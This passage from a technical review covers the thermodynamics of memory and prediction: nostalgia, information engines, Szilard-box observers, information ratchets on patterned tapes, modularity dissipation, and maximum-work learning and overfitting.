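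Quenneville and Sivak call the slow limit quasi-static, which in thermodynamics usually means a change so gradual that it wastes almost no energy. In their model, though, the signal stays constant for a long time and then switches suddenly. A system with a gap of kT ln 9 loses about 1.76 kT at each switch, however rare the switches are, so slowing the signal reduces only the loss per second.

Quenneville and Sivak also let the system's rates depend on the signal's value, and let the signal switch more readily in one direction than in the other. With suitable averages for the two speeds, the share stayed above the same floor for all the rates they tried. They suggested in a preprint that the floor should extend to systems and signals with more than two states, but in the published version they left these for future work.

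For systems in general, the bound could be much looser. Marzen and Crutchfield (2017) say in *Prediction and Power in Molecular Sensors* that nobody has shown that nostalgia must come close to the total dissipation. In an example from their model of a molecular sensor, nostalgia accounts for about a quarter of the power used, and changes that improve the sensor's predictions also increase its power use.

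The amounts of energy are also small. The 1.76 kT lost at each slow switch is about 9 per cent of the energy from one molecule of ATP. That could matter to a single molecule, but not to a system that uses thousands of kT for each signal change.

### A quantum version

Grimsmo (2013), in *Quantum correlations in predictive processes*, extended the equality for a single work step to quantum systems. He considers how much work someone could extract from a system S without disturbing X, a part of the environment correlated with S. When X changes, this amount falls by kT ln 2 for each bit of mutual information lost between S and X. As in the classical case, the lost information is the nonpredictive information.

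Grimsmo starts from a quantum extension of Landauer's principle rather than from nonequilibrium free energy, because it is unclear how to define that free energy for a quantum system when someone holds information about it elsewhere. This principle applies to systems whose states all have equal energy, and gives the average over many identical copies. Since X may also change while S responds to it, he restricts his result to a single update rather than a whole sequence.

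Quantum correlations can reduce the loss. Grimsmo measures them by quantum discord, the smallest amount of correlation that measuring one of the two systems must destroy. He divides the lost work into a classical part and a quantum part, and the quantum part is negative when the change in X increases the discord. In his example, S and X are qubits (quantum systems with two levels) that become correlated through a shared reservoir. From the third update on, the quantum part is negative, though the total loss remains positive. This saving cannot occur in a classical environment, so a system that follows a classical signal would not benefit from it.

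### From efficient memory to efficient agents

Still and colleagues conclude that any system built to keep memory must be predictive if it is to operate as efficiently as possible. They then claim more broadly that "on all scales energetic efficiency calls for predictive inference". Their result does not support this broader claim, which omits the condition that the system is built to keep memory.

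The information bottleneck makes the gap precise. If the data are the signal's present value and the relevant variable is its next value, the quantity the bottleneck minimises equals nostalgia when β is 1. If the next value depends on the past only through the present one, a memory cannot hold more information about the next value than about the present one. Nostalgia is therefore never negative, and a memory that stores nothing achieves the minimum of zero. For the golden mean process, storing anything becomes worthwhile only at a β of 2.71, well above 1.

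Still and colleagues avoid this outcome by looking for the greatest predictive power "at a desired level of system memory". This is a sensible way to choose between memories of the same size, as in the first and third rows of the table. But their theorem does not determine the desired level.

Still and colleagues argue that many biological functions need some correspondence between a molecule and its surroundings, so the molecule must have memory. They argue that efficiency also matters to organisms. For example, the motor protein kinesin can pull larger cargoes if it couples more efficiently to its environment. They also cite two molecular motors, F₁-ATPase and myosin V, whose maximum torque and force come close to what the energy in ATP allows. These figures are good evidence that some molecular machines waste little of their fuel, but they do not measure the information the machines hold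 about their surroundings. And if a function requires memory, that function, rather than the saving of energy, explains why the system has memory at all.

Following a changing signal also creates nostalgia. In the long run, the information a system gains while relaxing must equal the information it loses when the signal changes. The two-state system loses 0.146 nats at each work step and regains the same amount at each relaxation step. Brittain, Jones and Ouldridge (2017), in *What we learn from the learning rate*, examined this balance in continuous time, where the rate of gain is called the learning rate. In the long run, the learning rate equals the rate at which nostalgia arises, so a high learning rate would seem to be a sign of a bad sensor, although some researchers had proposed it as a sign of a good one.

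Brittain and colleagues modelled a receptor exposed to two possible concentrations of a molecule that binds to it. Adjusting the receptor to hold more information about the concentration almost always raised its learning rate too, and therefore its nostalgia. The receptors with the least nostalgia were mostly the ones that held the least information about the concentration.

*Energy and information flows in autonomous systems* (2022) suggests that evolution may select sensors that make parsimonious predictions. The article calls a sensor a worse predictor if it stores more information that is useless for predicting the signal's next value, and such a sensor produces more entropy. But a sensor can be worse in this sense and still have more predictive power. The two-state system with a 90 per cent match has almost five times the nostalgia of the one with a 70 per cent match, and more than four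 times the predictive power. Selection for low waste alone would favour the 70 per cent system, even though selection for good predictions would favour the other.

Memory and prediction in the 2012 result also cover only one step, which can make useful information look useless. Suppose a signal shows A or B, then a third value, "hold", and then the same letter again. While the signal is on "hold", the system's two states have equal energy and the system cannot move between them. When "hold" appears, the system's 0.368 nats of information about the letter count as nostalgia, because they do not help predict "hold". When the letter returns, the system's state is more informative about it than about "hold", so the nostalgia for that step is −0.368 nats. The two values cancel, so the system wastes nothing overall, although the first work step by itself appears wasteful. The equality still applies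 to such a signal, but nostalgia in a single step is a poor guide to whether information is worth keeping.

The system's dynamics are also fixed, so the result gives the waste for one particular way of responding to the signal and does not describe how a system might come to respond differently. Still and colleagues suggest, but do not derive, that if a simple principle underlies biological adaptation, it may reflect the importance of energetic efficiency.

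*On the thermodynamics of prediction under dissipative adaptation* (2020) tries to fill this gap. It infers from the 2012 result that any sufficiently efficient system must encode a compressed, predictive representation of its environment. The two-state system with no energy gap is a counterexample, since it wastes no energy yet doesn't represent its environment. The paper gives a separate argument for why systems would become efficient, based on the second law and the universe's low-entropy beginning. That argument is needed because the 2012 inequality does not imply that systems tend to become efficient.

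The result also assumes that the system has no effect on the signal. If the system does affect the signal, memory need not involve any waste. Brittain and colleagues give the example of two bound molecules that influence each other equally. At equilibrium, each can hold 0.56 nats of information about the other without dissipating anything. In *Intelligence as Useful Structure*, Djordjevic (2026) uses the 2012 result to argue that useless memory should not count towards intelligence, but accepts that the result does not explain how an intelligent system controls its surroundings.

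In a summary of their paper, Still and colleagues mention that a large memory could offset its own energy use by allowing better predictions, which a machine can exploit to reduce dissipation. The two-state system cannot do this. Once its behavior has settled, the signal does work on it at every step on average, and the system turns all of that work into heat.

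## Information engines: when memory earns back its cost

Unlike a system that merely follows a signal, the information engine in Still's 2017 paper can turn its information into work. It uses work to record something it measures, then uses the record to draw work from a heat bath. Still looked for the record that leaves the most work after subtracting the work used to make it.

### What a record costs and what it yields

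Three variables describe the engine. The data, x, are what the observer can measure, such as the particle's position in Szilard's box. The observer is the part of the engine that measures and remembers, and it can be a mechanical switch. The relevant quantity, y, is what the observer must know to extract work, and it depends on the extraction machinery. In Szilard's box, it is which side of the partition is empty. The memory, z, is the observer's record, and p(z|x) is the probability of each memory state given each possible measurement.

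Before the observer makes a record, the memory's state has nothing to do with the data, and their joint entropy is H[X] + H[Z]. Afterwards the two are correlated, and their joint entropy is lower by the mutual information I[X,Z]. If the average energy stays the same, the engine's nonequilibrium free energy has risen by kT I[X,Z], and by the second law this takes at least that much work. Extraction uses up the correlation between the memory and the relevant quantity. The free energy then falls by kT I[Y,Z], so the engine can deliver at most that much work. Subtracting the yield from the cost gives the minimum dissipation per cycle:

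W_in − W_out ≥ kT (I[X,Z] − I[Y,Z]).

The difference on the right-hand side is never negative, because the memory's information about y comes only through x. Still's term for this difference is "irrelevant information". If the data are a signal's present value and the relevant quantity is its next value, the difference is the nostalgia from the 2012 result.

Information can be irrelevant in two ways. It may go out of date before extraction starts, as the particle's exact position does while the particle bounces around its half of the box. Or it may be about something extraction cannot use, such as the particle's position relative to a fixed wall.

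Still's engine requires energy to make the record, not to erase it. In *Partially Observable Szilárd Engines*, Still and Daimer (2021) showed that a designer can shift the entire energy requirement from one step to the other by changing the relative sizes of the memory's two compartments.

To show how a poor record wastes work, Still takes Szilard's box and has the observer report which third of it holds the particle. This record contains ln 3 nats and takes at least 1.10 kT of work to make. Two times in three the particle is in an outer third, so the observer knows which half is empty and can extract kT ln 2. Otherwise the particle is in the middle third, on either side of the partition, and the record is no help. The average yield is at most (2/3) kT ln 2, or 0.46 kT, so the engine dissipates at least

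kT (ln 3 − (2/3) ln 2) ≈ 0.64 kT.

This is kT times the entropy of a coin that lands heads one time in three. The wasted part of the record is whether the particle is in the middle third, which has the same one-in-three probability. Knowing this does not help move the piston.

Finer reports do not reduce the waste. A report in quarters always identifies the empty half and so yields the full kT ln 2, but it requires twice that much energy and wastes 0.69 kT. A report in fifths wastes 1.05 kT. Only a report in halves avoids waste, because all its information is relevant to which half is empty.

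### The option of keeping nothing

An observer that records nothing also dissipates nothing, because it does no work on a memory and extracts none from the box. As Still points out, minimising dissipation at a single temperature "does not force the observer to do anything". An observer that records which half of the box the particle is in extracts kT ln 2 of work per cycle, but it has already used at least that much to make the record.

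Some further condition has to rule out the empty memory. For instance, if the observer must distinguish at least two regions of the box, reporting halves is the best choice. As with the 2012 result, the observer then keeps a memory because of the added condition, not because doing so saves energy.

An engine can seem to escape this limit, but only if we leave out some of the work needed to run it. Suppose the particle starts every cycle on the left. The engine can then run the same extraction procedure each time, without memory, and appears to produce net work from a single heat bath. But, as Still notes, putting the particle on the left takes at least kT ln 2 of work, which cancels the gain.

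### Two temperatures

A record can more than repay its cost if the engine makes it at a low temperature, T, and uses it at a higher one, T′. The cost is then at least kT I[X,Z], and the yield is at most kT′ I[Y,Z]. The engine must also heat and cool its parts, and Still assumes that these steps take no net work and do not disturb the memory. The net work per cycle then has the limit

W_out − W_in ≤ kT′ I[Y,Z] − kT I[X,Z].

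For Szilard's original engine, whose one bit of information is all relevant, the limit is k(T′ − T) ln 2, or 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per cycle at temperatures of 300 K and 600 K. The observer that reports thirds would lose work at those temperatures. To break even, it needs a temperature ratio T′/T of at least 2.38, which means a hot bath of at least 713 K if the cold bath stays at 300 K.

The net work comes from the temperature difference, which an engine can exploit without information. A conventional heat engine compresses its gas at the lower temperature and lets it expand at the higher one. In the ideal case it reaches the Carnot efficiency, 1 − T/T′, the highest possible for any engine between two baths. Szilard's engine can at best equal this. A temperature difference therefore makes memory worthwhile in an engine that depends on memory, but it gives a designer no reason to choose such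 an engine. A living cell can also make little use of temperature differences, because its parts are all at nearly the same temperature.

### The bottleneck as a rule for making work

To find the best record, Still maximises the limit on net work over all possible p(z|x). Dividing the limit by kT and reversing its sign turns this into minimising

I[X,Z] − β I[Y,Z], with β = T′/T.

This is the information bottleneck, and the two temperatures determine β, which the method leaves open. Here β is the work a nat of relevant information can yield at T′ divided by the work needed to store a nat at T.

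The best record satisfies

p(z|x) ∝ p(z) exp(−β D[p(y|x)‖p(y|z)]).

The relative entropy D measures how much the probabilities of y given the memory state differ from those given the full measurement. An observation is therefore most likely to be assigned to a memory state that gives similar probabilities. When the temperature ratio is high, each observation almost always goes to the best-matching state. The assignment is more random at a low ratio, which lowers I[X,Z] and so reduces the energy needed to make the record.

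Consider an engine that measures the latest symbol of a golden mean process and can extract work according to what it knows about the next one. With a cold bath at 300 K, the threshold β of 2.71 means that keeping a record yields no net work unless the hot bath is above 813 K. At a temperature ratio of 3.15, the memory with the highest net work registers half of the 1s and can yield about 0.02 kT per symbol. A memory that registers every 1 predicts as well as possible but loses at least 0.09 kT per symbol at that ratio.

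Still also optimised the extraction device instead of the memory. The limit on net work is then highest when the quantity relevant to the device is the one the data contain the most information about. This matches the Infomax principle, which Ralph Linsker proposed in 1988 for networks that process sensory input. An engine can thus do better by using more of the information it already has, without predicting anything new.

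Net work per cycle is only one possible goal. According to Still, an engine built for power or efficiency might need a different record, and time limits matter especially in biology.

### Engines that cannot see what they need to know

In Szilard's box the best record is obvious, because the observer can measure which half holds the particle. Still and Daimer made the problem harder by tilting the partition while the observer could still measure only the particle's horizontal position. Near either end of the box, that position shows which side is empty. In the region the partition crosses, the position only changes the probability that each side is empty. When the partition runs from corner to corner, this region fills the box, and even a perfect measurement of position gives at most 0.28 bits of information about which side is empty.

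If the observer of this last box records only whether the particle is in the left or right half, it stores one bit, of which 0.19 bits are relevant. This record yields more energy than it takes to store only when the hot temperature is more than 5.3 times the cold one. Still and Daimer computed the best memories with the bottleneck algorithm and found that they become worthwhile at a temperature ratio of about 3. These memories are probabilistic, meaning the same measurement can lead to different memory states. As the ratio rises, the best number of memory states goes from one, which means remembering nothing, to two, then three and so on.

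Still and Daimer show how randomness can save work by describing a memory made from a second box with one particle in it. After measuring x, the observer inserts dividers so that the compartment for each memory state z takes up a fraction p(z|x) of the box. The observer then slides the dividers slowly until each compartment takes up the fraction p(z), the average over all measurements. The particle stays in its original compartment, which serves as the record. Sliding the dividers takes kT I[X,Z] of work on average. If a measurement gives no information about which side of the first box is empty, the observer can insert a two-state memory's divider in the middle and leave it there, which takes no work and produces a random record.

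Irrelevant information also keeps these engines below the Carnot efficiency. The shortfall is

(T/T′) × (I[X,Z] − I[Y,Z]) / I[Y,Z].

When the partition is tilted so slightly that the uncertain region covers 1 per cent of the box, an engine with the best memory comes within 2.4 per cent of the Carnot efficiency at a temperature ratio of 2. If the partition instead runs from corner to corner, an observer at that ratio does best to remember nothing. With this partition, the engine still falls more than 40 per cent short of the Carnot efficiency at a ratio of 10, and about 11 per cent short at 80.

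Still and Daimer warn against ranking memories by the share of their information that is relevant. The memories that score best on that measure store almost nothing and yield almost no work. Memories can be compared fairly only if they take the same energy to run, yield the same work, or operate at the same temperature ratio.

### Three kinds of observer

Daimer and Still (2023) simplified the problem enough to solve most of it by hand in *The physical observer in a Szilárd engine with uncertainty*. In their engine, each observation either shows with certainty which side is empty or reveals nothing about it. They compared three kinds of observer. The first can use any memory. The second can use only "soft partitions", a small family of probabilistic memories with one adjustable probability. The third can only coarse-grain, meaning it divides the range of positions into intervals and always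 assigns the same memory state to every position in an interval.

The observers restricted to soft partitions did as well as the unrestricted ones, while those that could only coarse-grain did worse. The table gives the maximum net work per cycle when 40 per cent of observations are uninformative, calculated from Daimer and Still's formulas. The last column is for a memory that extracts as much work as possible, however much work it takes to make the record. Work is in units of kT, where T is the temperature at which the observer makes the record.

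| Temperature ratio T′/T | Best memory of any kind | Best coarse-graining | Memory that extracts the most work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.67 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0 | −0.26 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 1.02 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Below a ratio of about 2.2, an observer that can only coarse-grain does best to remember nothing. An unrestricted observer can gain net work from a ratio of 1.67, though very little at first. At a ratio of 3, coarse-graining loses a little over a fifth of the possible net work, and at 5 it loses less than 3 per cent.

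When the ratio is between 1.67 and 2, the best strategy uses two memory states. The observer usually assigns informative observations to the state that matches the empty side, and assigns uninformative ones to either state at random. Above 2, the best strategy adds a third state for "don't know", in which the observer leaves the piston alone. This state takes all the uninformative observations, along with two thirds of the informative ones just above a ratio of 2, 22 per cent at 3 and 4 per cent at 5. The observer gives up this usable information because doing so saves more energy on the record than it loses in work. With three states, whenever the observer does move the piston, it moves it the right way.

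If more than half of the observations are uninformative, two memory states are never best. As the temperature ratio rises, the observer goes straight from remembering nothing to using three states. This switch happens at a higher ratio when informative observations are rarer. When only one observation in ten is informative, the ratio must exceed 4.3.

Daimer and Still (2023), in *Thermodynamically rational decision making under uncertainty*, use the same engine to model decisions. They show how to translate any decision between two options into a Szilard engine, and they call an agent thermodynamically rational if it uses the memory with the largest net work. They present this as an alternative to theories that define rationality by a utility or reward that the modeller has to choose. By this standard, much of the research on information engines has a weakness, because it maximises the work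 extracted and ignores the energy spent on the record. Typical experiments run at a single temperature, where this strategy is worse than doing nothing, as the first row of the table shows.

These calculations leave out the energy needed to find the best memory before the engine starts. Daimer and Still don't count it because it becomes negligible when spread over the engine's many cycles. That is reasonable if the surroundings never change, but an agent in changing surroundings would have to find a new memory after each change, and it might not run for enough cycles to recover the energy spent. The calculations also assume that the engines run infinitely slowly and that the odds linking each observation to the empty side are known from the start.

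### Relevant information and predictive information

According to Still, relevant information is always about the future, because some time passes between making the record and extracting work. She concludes that an efficient observer must predict the relevant quantity, and that her analysis therefore generalises the 2012 result.

In the engines described so far, though, this prediction is very simple. The partition is already in place when the observer measures, so the particle stays on the same side until extraction, and the observer only has to assume that nothing will change. A tilted partition makes the task harder, but the observer is still inferring a hidden fact about the present rather than forecasting an event. The engine restores the box to its starting condition at the end of each cycle, so a longer memory would not help the observer predict where the particle will be next time.

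Still and Daimer mention a version that would require a real forecast, in which the observer would measure first and then decide where to insert the partition. To choose well, it would have to estimate the particle's velocity from successive positions and predict where the particle would be when the partition went in. They set this version aside because it would mix errors from the delay with errors from limited observation.

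A record can also be predictive without being relevant. Still imagines adding a second partition at right angles to the first and fixing it in place. A record of which side of this partition the particle is on would predict the result of any later check, for as long as the partition stayed there. But making this record would take kT ln 2 of energy, and it would yield no work because the second partition cannot move. An engine that minimised waste would therefore discard this information.

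Both notions are harder to apply if the observer can influence the relevant quantity. In her analysis, Still assumes that making the record leaves that quantity unchanged, and she defers true feedback to a later paper. *Information Thermodynamics of Agents* (2025), which analyses agents whose actions affect their next observation, suggests that in some such cases departing from predictive design "can be essential for optimizing energy use".

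The information an engine needs to extract work is most nearly the same as predictive information when its inputs form a series and depend on one another, because the next input is both what the engine has to predict and its next source of work. *A Demon that remembers* (2026) describes such an engine for a series of quantum systems. Its memory holds a belief state, a summary of past observations that gives the expected state of the next system, and the engine uses it to choose how to extract work. For sequences of symbols, *Thermodynamic Overfitting and Generalization* (2024) makes the stronger claim that an efficient engine's memory needs at least one state for each causal state of the sequence, and so predicts as well as possible.

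## Extracting work from a patterned sequence

Still's engines need two temperatures to gain net work, but an engine with one heat bath can gain work if it uses up something ordered as fuel. Suppose each symbol on a long tape is a one-particle box, with the particle on the left for 0 and on the right for 1. If the tape contains only 0s, an engine can let each particle spread slowly through its box, which yields kT ln 2 of work per symbol and leaves the symbol random.

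An engine can extract no work from a tape of fair coin tosses because the tape is already fully random. A tape that follows the golden mean process is only partly random, and the work an engine can extract from it depends on what the engine stores in its memory.

### The information-processing second law

Boyd, Mandal and Crutchfield (2015), in *Identifying Functional Thermodynamics in Autonomous Maxwellian Ratchets*, analysed a device they call an information ratchet. It moves along a tape in one direction and interacts with one symbol at a time. During each interaction, heat from the bath can change both the symbol and the device's internal state, and these changes raise or lower a weight. They proved that the average work the device delivers per symbol has the limit

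W ≤ kT ln 2 (h_out − h_in),

where h_in and h_out are the entropy rates, in bits per symbol, of the tape before and after the device has passed. This limit is the information-processing second law. If the device leaves the tape more ordered than before, the right-hand side is negative, and the device must use at least that much work.

Earlier limits used the entropy of single symbols, which ignores correlations between symbols. On a tape that alternates between 0 and 1 and is equally likely to start with either, each symbol by itself looks like a fair coin toss, so the single-symbol limit allows no work to be extracted. But the tape's entropy rate is zero, and a device that keeps track of the alternation can extract kT ln 2 per symbol. The single-symbol limit can also be too high. For some settings, the ratchet makes individual symbols more random while introducing correlations that make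 the tape as a whole more ordered. The limit then allows the ratchet to deliver work when it actually has to consume work.

The golden mean process has an entropy rate of 2/3 bit per symbol. If the device turns the tape into fair coin tosses, it can extract at most one third of kT ln 2 of work per symbol, which is 0.231 kT, or about 9.6 × 10⁻²² joules at 300 K.

A device that stores the last symbol can reach this limit. After a 1, the next symbol is certain to be 0, so the device lets the particle spread and gains kT ln 2. After a 0, the next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the device gains nothing. One third of the symbols follow a 1, so the average gain is (1/3) kT ln 2 per symbol.

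A device without memory has to treat every symbol as the toss of a biased coin that shows 0 two times in three. It can extract only 0.082 kT ln 2, or 0.057 kT, per symbol. Remembering one symbol quadruples the work to 0.231 kT, but the device would still have to process about 87 symbols to gain as much energy as splitting one molecule of ATP releases.

The higher figure already includes the energy needed to update the memory. Before each step, the memory and the next symbol have a joint entropy of 1.585 bits. Afterwards, the memory holds the symbol just read (0.918 bits) and the tape holds a random symbol (1 bit). The total entropy rises by a third of a bit, which corresponds to the extracted work. Still's engines use work to make a record because they leave the data in place and create a correlation with it, whereas the tape device moves the information into its memory and overwrites the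 original.

The limit applies to long-run averages for a device with finite memory. A device with unlimited blank memory could extract more by filling it with old data. The limit also applies only if the device's output does not affect later symbols.

### Why a device that handles one symbol at a time must predict

A particular device may not be able to reach the limit set by the information-processing second law. In *Above and Beyond the Landauer Bound*, Boyd, Mandal and Crutchfield (2017) calculated how much a device loses because it can control only part of the tape at a time, a loss they call modularity dissipation.

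At each step, the device can change its own memory and the current symbol. Together these form the active part, and the other symbols on the tape stay fixed. The least work needed to change the active part depends only on its own entropy, and equals kT times the fall in that entropy. A device that controlled the whole tape at once could do better, because the entropy of the whole is less than the sum of the entropies of its parts by the mutual information between them. Subtracting one minimum from the other gives

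W_diss ≥ kT (I_before − I_after),

where I is the mutual information, in nats, between the active part and the rest of the tape. Correlations are a source of work, but only for a device that can act on both correlated parts. If a step destroys a correlation between the active part and the rest, the device loses the work that the correlation could have provided.

Extraction leaves behind random symbols that contain no information about anything else, so only correlations with the coming symbols matter. Before a step, the memory and the current symbol together hold some information about the coming symbols. The step randomizes the current symbol, so any of this information that has not passed into memory is lost. On a golden mean tape, a memoryless device loses 0.252 bits at every step, which wastes 0.174 kT, the difference between 0.231 and 0.057 kT.

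Boyd and colleagues proved that an extractor has no modularity dissipation if and only if its memory is fully predictive. To avoid this loss in the first step, the memory must store all the information the first symbol carries about the future. In the second step, it must also store whatever the second symbol adds, and so on along the tape. The memory therefore always holds all the information the past carries about the future. A device could avoid this requirement by acting on the whole tape at once, but an agent that receives its inputs over time cannot do that.

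A device can extract more work even if its memory only partly predicts the next symbol. For the golden mean process, the maximum work is (0.082 + I) kT ln 2, where I is the number of bits the memory holds about the next symbol. A memory that registers half of the 1s at random holds 0.109 bits, so the maximum is 0.191 kT ln 2. Unlike in Still and colleagues' setting, more predictive information always raises the maximum work here, at a fixed rate of kT ln 2 per bit.

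Storing nonpredictive information does not reduce the work an extractor gets in the long run. A device that remembers the last two symbols stores 0.667 bits more than it needs, yet it still extracts one third of kT ln 2 per symbol. It has already overwritten the earlier symbols on the tape, so the unneeded information in its memory has no correlation with the tape left to lose. Under the theorem, an efficient extractor must therefore store all the predictive information, but it may also store nonpredictive information. Causal states are the smallest memory that meets this requirement.

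*A Demon that remembers* derives an upper limit on the work that an agent without quantum memory can extract from a sequence of correlated quantum systems if it must process them in order.

### Writing a pattern instead of using one

A device can also run in the opposite direction, using work to write a pattern onto a random tape. The second law requires at least one third of kT ln 2 of work per symbol to write the golden mean process over fair coin tosses. A device that remembers the last symbol it wrote has enough information to choose the next one, but it uses kT ln 2 of work per symbol, three times the minimum.

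The waste occurs when the device writes a 0. Its memory then ends up in state A whether the previous symbol was 0 or 1, so the memory no longer records which it was. This loses one bit of information two thirds of the time. The previous symbol is still on the tape, and a device that could read it could clear its memory without waste. But this device has already moved past it, so it must erase the information and dissipate the energy that Landauer's principle requires.

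A device that stores the next symbol it will write avoids the waste. At each step, it writes the stored symbol to the tape and replaces it with a new one. If it has just written a 0, it stores the random symbol that was on the tape, which takes no work. If it has just written a 1, the next symbol must be 0, so it erases the random symbol to 0, which takes kT ln 2 of work. It does this in one third of steps, so the average work is (kT ln 2)/3 per step, which is the minimum.

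Boyd and colleagues call such a memory retrodictive. It holds the information shared by the output's past and future, and its contents depend only on future output. They proved that retrodictive memory is sufficient to eliminate modularity dissipation in a pattern generator, but not that it is necessary. In a family of generators of the golden mean process that range from predictive to retrodictive, they found that dissipation fell steadily as the memory held less information about past output.

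Garner derived the extra work for any generator that writes a pattern piece by piece from a finite memory. This work is kT times the information about past output that the memory discards during a step and that future output will never reveal. He calls this "discarded cryptic information". In the golden mean process, it is the identity of the symbol before a 0.

He also constructed a more efficient generator for any pattern with a finite number of causal states. Inside the device, an epsilon-machine produces symbols some steps ahead, and a buffer stores them until the device writes them to the tape. The buffered symbols let the epsilon-machine clear its memory reversibly. The golden mean process needs a delay of one symbol, which gives the device that remembers its next symbol. For some other patterns, no finite delay removes all the waste, but a long enough delay brings it as close to zero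 as desired.

Garner used this generator to show that no device can extract more work than the information-processing second law allows. He imagined a loop of tape passing through a generator, which writes a pattern, and then an extractor, which randomises the tape again. If the extractor delivered more work than the best generator used, the loop would turn heat from a single bath entirely into work. The loop also shows that whatever made the pattern had to use at least as much work as an extractor can recover, so an agent gains only if something else has supplied that work.

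A device can also read the pattern without changing it, as Garner's forecaster does. The table compares all these devices on the golden mean process, using the formulas of Boyd and colleagues and of Garner. Work is in units of kT ln 2 per symbol, and a negative number means the device uses work.

| What the device does | What its memory holds | Work delivered | Work wasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracts work | Nothing | 0.082 | 0.252 |
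| Extracts work | Last symbol read | 0.333 | 0 |
| Extracts work | Last two symbols read | 0.333 | 0 |
| Writes the pattern | Last symbol written | −1 | 0.667 |
| Writes the pattern | Next symbol to write | −0.333 | 0 |
| Only reads the pattern | Last symbol read | −0.667 | 0.667 |

The forecaster and the predictive generator waste the same amount because, as Garner explains, both leave the pattern on the tape and then discard information about it. For a forecaster that knows nothing about the future beyond what the past reveals, the discarded cryptic information equals Still and colleagues' nostalgia. The generator can eliminate this waste by deciding its output in advance, but the forecaster cannot because it does not control the symbols it reads.

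The same memory of the last symbol is therefore ideal for extracting work from this process but wasteful for writing or merely following it. Thermodynamic efficiency favors causal states as an agent's memory only if the agent extracts work from the pattern.

### Choosing the agent that extracts the most work

The extractors above were designed for a known process. An agent in a new environment would first have to learn which process it faces. In *Thermodynamic Machine Learning through Maximum Work Production*, Boyd and colleagues asked what happens if work is the only measure of success. They consider a population of agents, each with its own model of the environment. They give every agent a copy of the same finite sequence of symbols and select the agent that extracts the most work.

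An agent's model affects its work through the energy levels it applies to each symbol. Suppose the agent assigns probability q to the symbol that turns out to be on the tape. It follows the ideal procedure for recovering free energy, with its predicted probabilities in place of the actual ones. Raising each symbol's energy to match its predicted probability takes −kT ln q of work for the actual symbol, and slowly returning the levels to zero yields kT ln 2 if there are two possible symbols. The net gain is

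kT (ln 2 + ln q).

A symbol that the agent was sure of yields the full kT ln 2. A symbol to which it gave probability 1/2 yields nothing, and one to which it gave probability 0.1 loses 1.61 kT. Adding up the gains for a sequence of L symbols from an alphabet of size m gives

W = kT (ln P + L ln m),

where P is the probability that the agent's model gives to the whole sequence. The second term is the same for every agent, so the agent that extracts the most work is the one whose model makes the data most probable. Statisticians call this the maximum-likelihood model, and choosing it is a standard method in machine learning.

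The stretch 0010100100010 from the golden mean process illustrates the rule. An agent that starts in state A and uses the true model gains kT ln 2 from each of the four 0s that follow a 1, or 2.77 kT in total. The best memoryless agent gives 1 a probability of 4/13, its frequency in the data, and gains 0.99 kT. An agent that has the right two states but fits their probabilities to the data gives a 1 after a 0 a probability of 4/9, instead of the true model's 1/2. It gains 2.83 kT on this sequence, slightly more than the true model. On later symbols it would do slightly worse than the true model, averaging 0.227 kT per symbol instead of 0.231 kT.

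The equivalence between maximum work and maximum likelihood holds within a restricted class of agents. Boyd and colleagues considered only agents that would waste no energy if their models were correct. By the earlier result about modularity, the memories of such agents already follow the causal states of their models, so prediction is partly built into the candidates before selection chooses among them.

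The selection also comes from outside the agents. Boyd and colleagues distinguish their procedure from physical systems that adapt as they run, and they leave open how far driven systems tend towards maximum work on their own.

The agent in their worked example had no memory. It learned how often up and down spins occurred in a sequence but could not learn the order of the spins. They left learning with memory, and the selected agent's performance on new data, to later work.

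### Thermodynamic overfitting

An agent overfits when it predicts its training data very well but fails on everything that follows. With enough memory, it could store the 13 symbols above and expect exactly that sequence. It would then extract 13 kT ln 2, or 9.0 kT, but would lose a large amount of work as soon as a different symbol appeared.

Under the formula, an agent loses an infinite amount of work if its model gives zero probability to a symbol that then occurs. For example, a memoryless agent that sees only 000 in training does best on those data by expecting only 0s. It gains 2.08 kT in training, then loses an infinite amount of work at the first 1. A real device cannot raise an energy level without limit, so its loss would be finite, but it could still be much larger than its gains.

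*Thermodynamic Overfitting and Generalization* gives a formula for an agent's long-run performance on new data. The agent's waste per symbol is kT times the average relative entropy between the true probabilities of the next symbol and the agent's predictions. This is the mismatch cost applied to prediction. For the memoryless golden mean extractor, the formula again gives a waste of 0.174 kT per symbol.

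The paper then tests engines with one, two or three memory states on sequences from a randomly generated process with five causal states, training each engine on between 1 and 100 symbols. For any pattern of transitions between memory states, the probabilities that maximise work are the observed frequencies of each symbol in each state. The researchers could therefore find the best engine exactly by checking every possible pattern of transitions.

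During training, engines with more memory always extracted at least as much work as those with less. When trained on fewer than about 20 symbols, they often extracted kT ln 2 per symbol, meaning they had found a model that reproduced the training sequence with certainty. On new data from the same process, three-state engines trained on up to about 50 symbols had infinite losses because at least one memory state had never received a symbol that could occur there, and so assigned it zero probability.

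The process has five causal states, so the three-state engine's memory is too small for full efficiency. After training on about 100 symbols, the engine still extracted nearly the maximum possible work from new data.

The paper proposes two remedies, each based on a physical penalty that training would otherwise ignore. One counts the energy needed to set up the engine's predictions, which is −kT ln q for each probability q in the model. The best probabilities are then the observed frequencies after adding one to every count. The agent that had seen 000 would assign a probability of 1/5 to a 1, and it would lose 0.92 kT on the first 1.

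The other remedy assumes that the engine starts in a random memory state and has to synchronise with its input. Until it does, it predicts from the wrong state. This penalises models whose states make very different predictions, unless the data strongly support the differences.

In a test with 200 sequences of 50 symbols each, three-state engines trained without any penalty did best in training and worst on new data, while those trained with both penalties did the reverse. In further tests with sequences of 4 to 128 symbols, engines trained with both penalties seemed to benefit from more memory even when data were scarce, whereas the other methods did better with less memory on short sequences. For two simpler processes that need only two memory states, a third state never helped on average.

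These results show that penalties with a physical interpretation can improve learning. They are weaker evidence for the paper's suggestion that physical laws jointly create the conditions for predictive intelligence, because the researchers chose the size of the set-up penalty and included each penalty in the quantity that training maximises. Adding one to every count is also Laplace's rule of succession, which statisticians derive from a uniform prior without reference to energy.

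### The costs of learning

The analysis of maximum-work learning leaves out several uses of energy, and copying the data is the easiest to estimate. Every candidate needs its own copy of the training sequence, because extracting work destroys the data. Writing a copy over a random two-symbol tape takes at least kT ln 2 of work per symbol, which is also the most that any agent can extract from the copy. Training therefore cannot yield net work, and it consumes net work unless every candidate predicts its copy with certainty.

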